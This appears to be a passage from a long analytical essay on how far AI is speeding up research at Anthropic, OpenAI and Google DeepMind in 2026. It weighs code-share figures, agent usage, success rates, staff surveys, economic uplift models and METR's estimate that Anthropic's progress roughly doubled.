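AI may also make the leaks more valuable. Building something a competitor has already shown to work is a better-defined task than deciding what to try next, and Narayanan expects people to hand the well-defined tasks over to AI. A follower with a good public model might therefore speed up its copying more than the leader speeds up its search for new ideas.

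## What is measured of researchers' output inside the labs

The size of any lead from a withheld model depends partly on how much the model speeds up its users' work. Outsiders cannot measure this labour uplift. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information" by the companies.

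The figures Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026 cover code, agents' running time, experiments, completed tasks and staff estimates of how much AI helped them. All of these are easier to measure than research progress, and any of them can rise without it.

### Code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and because ordinary software automatically generates some of the rest.

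The share of code that Claude writes is, by itself, a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and Claude now writes 80% of her code. If her total is still 100 lines, she has gained only the time that 80 of them used to take her. If she still writes 100 lines herself and Claude adds 400, her output has risen fivefold. In 2025, a writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value.

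Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number had stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself instead of only suggesting code for an engineer to paste in. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no direct reason to pad the count. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agreed.

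Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which outside programs use its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer supervising the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but counting them as four years of output overstates their value, because Anthropic would probably have assigned someone to make them earlier if they had been worth that much of an engineer's time.

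Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and associates the jump with the withheld model Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's staff got wide access to the model only on 24 February, with five weeks of the quarter left. If output had stayed at 2.5 times the old level until then, it would have had to average nearly 11 times the old level for the rest of the quarter to reach 5.8 overall. In the next quarter, when staff had the model throughout, the figure was only 8. Part of the increase therefore probably came from something else, such as engineers learning to leave agents to work alone for longer.

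### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's main measure is the time that agents spend running. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of one agent's running time, for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than humans' total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, which is possible because a researcher can run several agents at once. The count includes subagents, which an agent launches to do parts of its task.

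Running time measures how much researchers use agents, but it can be a poor guide to how much useful work the agents do. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task still adds eight hours to the total. A model that completed a task in half the time would be more useful but would add less to the total.

OpenAI also valued its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges outside customers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain equipment. The heaviest users consumed roughly twelve times as much as the median, so an average for the whole group probably describes few of them well.

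The figures rose quickly in the autumn. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's October numbers as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day and $2,400 in spending for the median researcher. Median spending had quadrupled in about two months. The median researcher's output very probably had not, so the increase mainly reflects the rapid adoption of agents, and perhaps a move to more expensive models.

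The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. The rise coincided with growing use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. If a company doubles its chips and each researcher then runs twice as many experiments of the same size, the extra chips alone could explain the increase.

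A count of experiments also gives a small test the same weight as a large one. When an agent can set up a test in minutes, a researcher may run ten that would not have seemed worth the effort before. Some will produce useful results, and others will only use up computing time. To isolate the effect of AI, OpenAI would have to compare how many useful results teams found with the same computing power, some with agents and some without.

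Requests for technical help at OpenAI provide more modest evidence. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Agents have apparently taken over some of this troubleshooting, saving time for both the researchers who need help and the colleagues who would have provided it. The fall in requests does not show how much time agents save, but people generating unnecessary work would not easily explain it.

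### Success rates and the choice of tasks

A more useful measure would be how often agents complete the work researchers give them. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer is not sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

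Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, counting a session as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. Because the agent and the judge come from the same family of models, the judge may miss the agent's mistakes. Users may also have left mistakes uncorrected because they didn't check the work, as Anthropic's employees have more output from agents than they can read.

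The same concern applies to Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that Claude's share by this standard was below 1% in February. The rise is striking, but the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The agents' success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI defined by how long a person would need. But over the last six months of that period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Leaving out tasks with an unclear outcome may also have made the agents look more successful than they were,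 because success is hardest to establish on vague research problems.

By October, agents were completing 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March, and 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. OpenAI cautions that researchers had also changed what they delegated.

Averages of this kind depend on the mix of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. At those rates, if a researcher delegates ten tasks of each kind, the agents succeed at about 52% of them. If the researcher switches to fifteen checks and five coding tasks, the success rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents have not improved. The average can also understate improvement, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder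 work.

Even an accurate success rate does not translate directly into labour uplift. For example, a task might take a researcher six hours by hand, or half an hour to explain to an agent and check. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and the researcher otherwise does the whole task by hand, it takes 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours of human time on average, a labour uplift of about 1.4. If the researcher could rescue half of the failures with an extra hour of guidance each, and spent that hour only on those, the average would fall to about 2.8 hours and the uplift would rise to about 2.2. The time people spend helping agents can therefore matter as much as how often the agents succeed alone, and neither company has published figures for that time.

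### What researchers report about themselves

Labs can also ask the researchers. In Anthropic's March poll, the median estimate was 4 for the kinds of project that respondents would have been working on anyway. That wording was meant to exclude jobs like the 800 fixes, which people took on only because AI made them easy. Respondents were comparing Mythos Preview with having no AI at all, so even an exact answer would not show how far ahead they were of a rival using a good public model.

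Anthropic suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the subtleties of the question. Redwood Research was even more sceptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Timelines here are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability.

METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 employees. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, automating research. Its view of what the model could do rested mainly on the survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers, and found that Anthropic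 had counted one missing response as negative. With 16 respondents, a single answer changes the result by about six percentage points.

METR also criticised the argument based on the survey, because AI could substantially speed up research long before it automated all of it. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of other evidence. The March poll had eight times as many respondents, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't help if most people misjudge their own speed in the same direction.

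In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had seen people overestimate how much AI sped them up. Experienced programmers worked on issues in open-source projects, and METR assigned each issue at random to be done with or without AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa, who recounts the result, attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

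The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI's usefulness, because the programmers had models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than Mythos Preview. It is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their speed by the same proportion, their median answer of 4 would fall to a little under 3, but there is no reason to expect the error to stay the same as the tools and their users change.

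By 2026 METR was finding benefits. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to new data on how AI accelerates software developers. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR reported an uplift of around 2. METR could not run another randomised trial to check such estimates because developers were too unwilling to work without AI, which suggests that they found it valuable. This reluctance would also distort any trial, since the remaining people and tasks would probably be those for which AI made the least difference.

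OpenAI asked its staff about the value of AI in a different way. In a survey of 101 people, described in its November report, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that was the most they would give up, they expected 60% of the team with agents to produce as much as the whole team without them, which implies an uplift of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A team with an uplift of 4 could lose 75% of its members and still produce as much as before. Researchers may value colleagues for more than their output, and the two companies' staff and tools differ. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked.

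### From eight times the code to a labour uplift

Kwa's July 2026 analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code also gives an estimate of labour uplift that does not rely on anyone's impression of it. His simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time that went to coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI speeds up only coding. In this model, researchers do best by dividing their time as before, so the amount of other work stays the same. Multiplying code by 8 then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

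The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. To see how much this mattered, Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can take the place of another. With a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, just as a left shoe is of little use without a right one. With a high elasticity, code can replace much of the other work. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding and s is the elasticity between code and other work, then with β at 0.5:

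labour uplift = [0.5 × g^(s − 1) + 0.5]^(1/(s − 1))

rise in code output = g^s / (labour uplift)^(s − 1)

For example, when s is 2, the first formula reduces to (g + 1) / 2. Code output rises eightfold if g is about 4.8, which gives a labour uplift of about 2.9. Kwa's other results are very similar:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Labour uplift |
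|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so producing eight times the code would require AI to have made coding extremely fast. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa points out that the near-perfect balance is partly luck, since the elasticity has almost no effect when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

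The result is much more sensitive to β. In the Cobb-Douglas version, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, because 8^(1/3) = 2, and a smaller uplift if they spent less. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β but keeps it at 0.5 throughout. Anthropic could improve the estimate by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had coding agents.

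In his calculation, Kwa also treats every line of code as equally valuable. He relaxed this assumption by separating low-stakes code from high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment, and supposing that AI helps less with high-stakes code. If the two kinds once took equal coding time, AI would have sped up low-stakes code about 23 times and high-stakes code 2.8 times, for a labour uplift of about 2.5. Across the splits he finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7.

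AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers who completed issues both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the labour uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the more recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. But he concedes that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

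A deeper objection is that code that takes little effort to write tends to be less valuable. Kwa's examples come from METR, where people have used AI to diagram all the dependencies in a project, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. His model allows for some of this, since each additional piece of code adds less than the one before, but it also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. People may write more code simply because it is fun with AI, in which case the amount of code is no longer a good sign of its value.

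These doubts compound. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy as a person's and half of what remains has almost no value, eight times as many lines amount to about 2.7 times as much useful code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a labour uplift of 1.6. Kwa doubts that the problems are large enough to push the true figure below 2, partly because AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. He settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone. That is a reasonable central guess, but his case that the figure exceeds 2 is weaker than the stability of the numbers in the table suggests.

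### From labour uplift to acceleration

A labour uplift of between 1.5 and 3 at Anthropic in mid-2026 would fit most of this evidence, after allowing for padded code and people's tendency to overestimate their own speed. OpenAI's survey answers imply a figure in the same range, but the company's other data mainly measure how much its researchers use agents.

How much an uplift of that size speeds up a developer's overall progress depends on how much that progress relies on people and how much on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power held constant, an uplift of 1.5 would make research about 1.25 times as fast, and an uplift of 3 about 1.8 times as fast. To double its research speed, a developer would need an uplift of about 3.5.

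Other estimates of that threshold are far higher. Redwood Research's post on Mythos puts it at around 5. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 if the staff poll was right. A labour uplift of 4 would therefore mean an acceleration of slightly more than 2 under Greenblatt's formula, but would be far below the threshold by Anthropic's estimate.

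Kwa's figure is for researchers who do every step of their work faster, but running many agents at once may be more like hiring extra staff. Extra staff can test more ideas in parallel, but they may duplicate one another's work, and they cannot begin an experiment that depends on the result of one still running.

Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, this multiplies the combined input to research by about 1.6 annually, even if AI contributes nothing. A developer with more chips and better agents therefore could not tell from its researchers' output alone how much each had contributed to its progress, or whether that progress had sped up. To find out, it would need to measure how quickly its models were improving, as METR tried to do at Anthropic in October 2026.

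## Whether the labs' overall progress has sped up

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

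The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR knew the day each model became available to most employees, so withheld and public models can be placed on one timeline. An outsider relying on general release dates would have dated the first Mythos-class model to June, although Anthropic's staff had one in February.

METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

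### Measuring a change of pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score, because no single benchmark can track progress for long. Models soon answer nearly everything on it correctly, and after that it cannot distinguish a good model from a better one. The index estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a formula of this kind:

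expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is 50% when C equals D. When C is far above D, the expected score is close to 100% whatever the exact value of C, so estimating C requires harder benchmarks.

Points on the index have no natural unit. A steady rise corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task that models can complete, as dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. A straight line on the chart therefore already represents rapid progress, and a steepening line represents acceleration.

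Epoch AI tested whether capabilities have accelerated by fitting a straight line to the scores, then a line whose slope may change at a single date, then several curves that bend gradually. Extra flexibility always improves the fit, so Epoch AI chooses between the straight line and the two-slope line using a statistical criterion that penalises added flexibility. For the two-slope line, it defines acceleration as the later slope divided by the earlier one.

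METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress before then. By dprkay's account, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. METR's published estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Anthropic's acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
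| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

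That assumption matters more as models near the top scores on the available benchmarks, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If two models score 97% and 99% on the hardest test, the distance between them on the index depends heavily on how much harder the last few questions are than the rest, and the scores alone give little information about that.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that the Anthropic-only analysis understates the company's earlier progress, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so a scale based on everyone's models measures Anthropic's inaccurately and the lower figure is misleading. Any estimate of Anthropic's lead depends heavily on which explanation is right, because an acceleration of 1.4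 adds less than five months of ordinary progress a year, while 1.9 adds nearly eleven.

The overall judgement of about 2 rests on AECI and other evidence. Most of the METR team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The judgement applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much.

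METR apparently did not set out to confirm its own view, since Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Earlier estimates had been rising. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave at least 1.5, and a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7.

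### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be making its overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share is below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

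Anthropic's researchers did not agree on the cause. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and a third researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

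Staff were much more confident about their own speed. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even so, labour uplift would have to be well above 2 for AI to have nearly doubled the company's overall progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers an uplift of around 10.

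Most of this help still relied on people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". The 80% figure also covers every kind of AI, so some of the speed-up may have come from models that rivals could buy. That part would not give Anthropic an advantage over a rival that used those models equally well.

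### What the redactions leave for outsiders to judge

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report includes a table describing what METR saw but could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

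Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

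Readers can therefore be more confident in some of METR's conclusions than in others. Benchmark scores for public models offer some independent evidence that Anthropic sped up. The estimate that its pace doubled depends more on METR's judgement, because outsiders cannot test the evidence or try weighing it differently. Readers have to take METR's conclusion about AI's share of the acceleration almost entirely on trust. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that conclusion.

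METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, so the redactions do not imply that the hidden evidence is weak. But that evidence might not have convinced readers, since METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. It is reasonable to treat the doubling as the opinion of well-informed experts, which is stronger evidence than a company's announcement but weaker than a result that others can reproduce.

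METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers METR's central finding significant, but thinks the limits on access raise the question of what a meaningful independent evaluation would require.

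### Mythos Preview as a jump or a new trend

Claude Mythos Preview scored so well that some observers suspected a one-off improvement. Training an unusually large model could produce such a jump without changing the rate of progress before or after it. For a developer's lead, it matters whether the pace itself has increased. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 7.5 points would equal six months of progress, while doubling the pace would add an extra year of progress at the old rate for every year it lasted.

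Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the theory of a single jump, but he argues that the unreleased models rule it out because their scores continue along the steeper line. METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

The unreleased models do not rule out a combination of a one-time jump and a steeper slope. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also matched the data quite well. The factor was 1.69 if the slope changed ten weeks after the model's arrival, which allows time for the model to affect research. Part of METR's factor of 1.9 might therefore be a single gain that Anthropic cannot expect to repeat each year.

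Some delay is likely, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and its successor takes time to train. METR's comparison begins in October 2025, four months before Anthropic's staff had wide access to Mythos Preview, so the model can at most have sustained or added to an acceleration that was already under way by then.

dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. If so, newer internal models may be speeding up research more than older ones did, as the argument for a growing lead requires. But the error bars are large, and dprkay concedes that the pattern could be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

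The redrawn chart also roughly shows how far ahead unreleased versions can be. Two models in METR's data have the same dates as public models, which dprkay takes to mean that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. The gaps within the pairs are 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Most of Anthropic's head start in those cases would have come from having the model earlier rather than from having a better version.

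### Reasoning training as a rival explanation

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers an explanation that does not require AI to have sped up research. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Nostalgebraist analyzed each developer separately and found that most of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

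If reasoning models had doubled the pace of progress and AI agents had then doubled it again, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company, at different times. Anthropic's may have come later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning after OpenAI did. On this account, Anthropic now progresses faster than OpenAI because it was already slightly faster before its doubling.

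An industry-wide trend can speed up like this because a different company has come to dominate it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found a similar effect in the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even though neither company's growth rate had changed much.

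Like nostalgebraist, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about the period since then, when METR believes AI became the main cause. A faster pace that lasts a year is weak evidence for AI's contribution. The gains from a new training method might be expected to fade after a while, but OpenAI's progress stayed on its steeper line after 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. METR may have much better evidence, but it is among the material that Anthropic removed.

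Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two. He accepts that AI greatly increased the research labour available to Anthropic, but attributes some of the acceleration to progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. The Epoch index cannot separate these causes because it measures only how capable each model is. Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might come closer.

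### Anthropic's August risk report

In August 2026, before METR had finished its work, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

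The disagreement may come partly from the use of different baselines. Benzinga describes Anthropic's factor as relative to how fast the work would have gone without AI, while METR's headline figure is relative to Anthropic's own past pace. By METR's October estimates, the company was moving about twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. A company in that position could truthfully say that AI had not yet doubled its speed, even though it was moving twice as fast as before.

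METR nevertheless concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) was more critical of the February report, writing that it would probably have rejected that report's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

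The August episode shows that outsiders can learn little from a company's choice of a round number. The public wording suggested that Anthropic was clearly on one side of 2, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

Counting discoveries is one way to look for acceleration without relying on a company's private data. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. This method is better for measuring AI's effect on research in general than its effect on one developer, because training methods that a company keeps secret don't appear in the public count, however fast the company finds them.

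### Google DeepMind's steady trend

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

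Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 29 November 2026).

His remark does not necessarily contradict the October report. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI can be a major factor in a company's progress without speeding that progress up. For example, if research would have slowed to 80% of its old rate without AI, and AI makes it 1.25 times as fast, the company is back at its old rate. Its acceleration is then 1, even though AI contributes a lot. Google's pace may also have changed after October. Faster releases are poor evidence of faster progress, because a company can release models more often by making each step smaller.

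A trend in test scores is stronger evidence than a general remark in an interview, so Google's October report is still the better guide to the company's progress up to October.

### Why Anthropic and Google might differ

The two companies could be progressing similarly but measuring their progress differently. From Anthropic's data alone, METR's estimates of the company's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. At the low end, Anthropic's trend would look nearly as steady as Google's. Google used its own index, and the choice of benchmarks could easily hide or exaggerate a modest acceleration.

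The companies' figures for automation are even harder to compare. Google's 88% implies that about 12% of code changes needed no human contribution. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development covers a wider range of work and includes tasks that a person supervised, so the two numbers do not show that Anthropic had automated twice as much as Google.

Different baselines could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. If Google had adopted large-scale reasoning training earlier, its baseline would already include any resulting speedup. Two companies could then be improving equally fast today while only one reported an acceleration. Comparing their current slopes on the same index would avoid this problem.

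Computing power is a less convincing explanation. Google used it to explain one model's high score, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic may still have increased its research compute faster than Google did, which would have let its staff test more of the ideas that AI helped them implement. In that case, AI and computing power would both have contributed to the acceleration, and Google might see a similar one if it ran more experiments.

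Anthropic may also have actually gained more from AI than Google. Its researchers had Mythos Preview from February, while Google could use that model only for cybersecurity. Google had its own coding tools and reported that AI wrote most of its production code, so Anthropic is unlikely to have gained more simply by having AI write more code. The advantage would have to come from better models, or from using them more effectively to choose, run and interpret experiments.

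If Anthropic and Google were progressing at the same pace before October 2025, and Anthropic then doubled its pace while Google's stayed the same, Anthropic would have gained a year of ordinary progress on Google by October 2026. A gain that large should be visible in the gap between their models.

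## Whether research gains feed on themselves or run into compute limits

If a withheld model doubles its developer's pace of progress and the pace then stays constant, the developer's lead over its rivals grows by the same amount each year. The lead would grow much faster if this research produced better models that sped up the next round of research. But this loop could weaken if good ideas become too hard to find or the developer lacks the chips to test them.

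### Improvements that get harder to find

Software efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the chips. Research raises efficiency, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling usually takes more work than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of this process. Expressed in terms of all the research done so far, it amounts to:

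software efficiency = constant × (cumulative research input)^r

The exponent r measures returns to research effort as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative input makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, a developer has to quadruple cumulative input to double efficiency.

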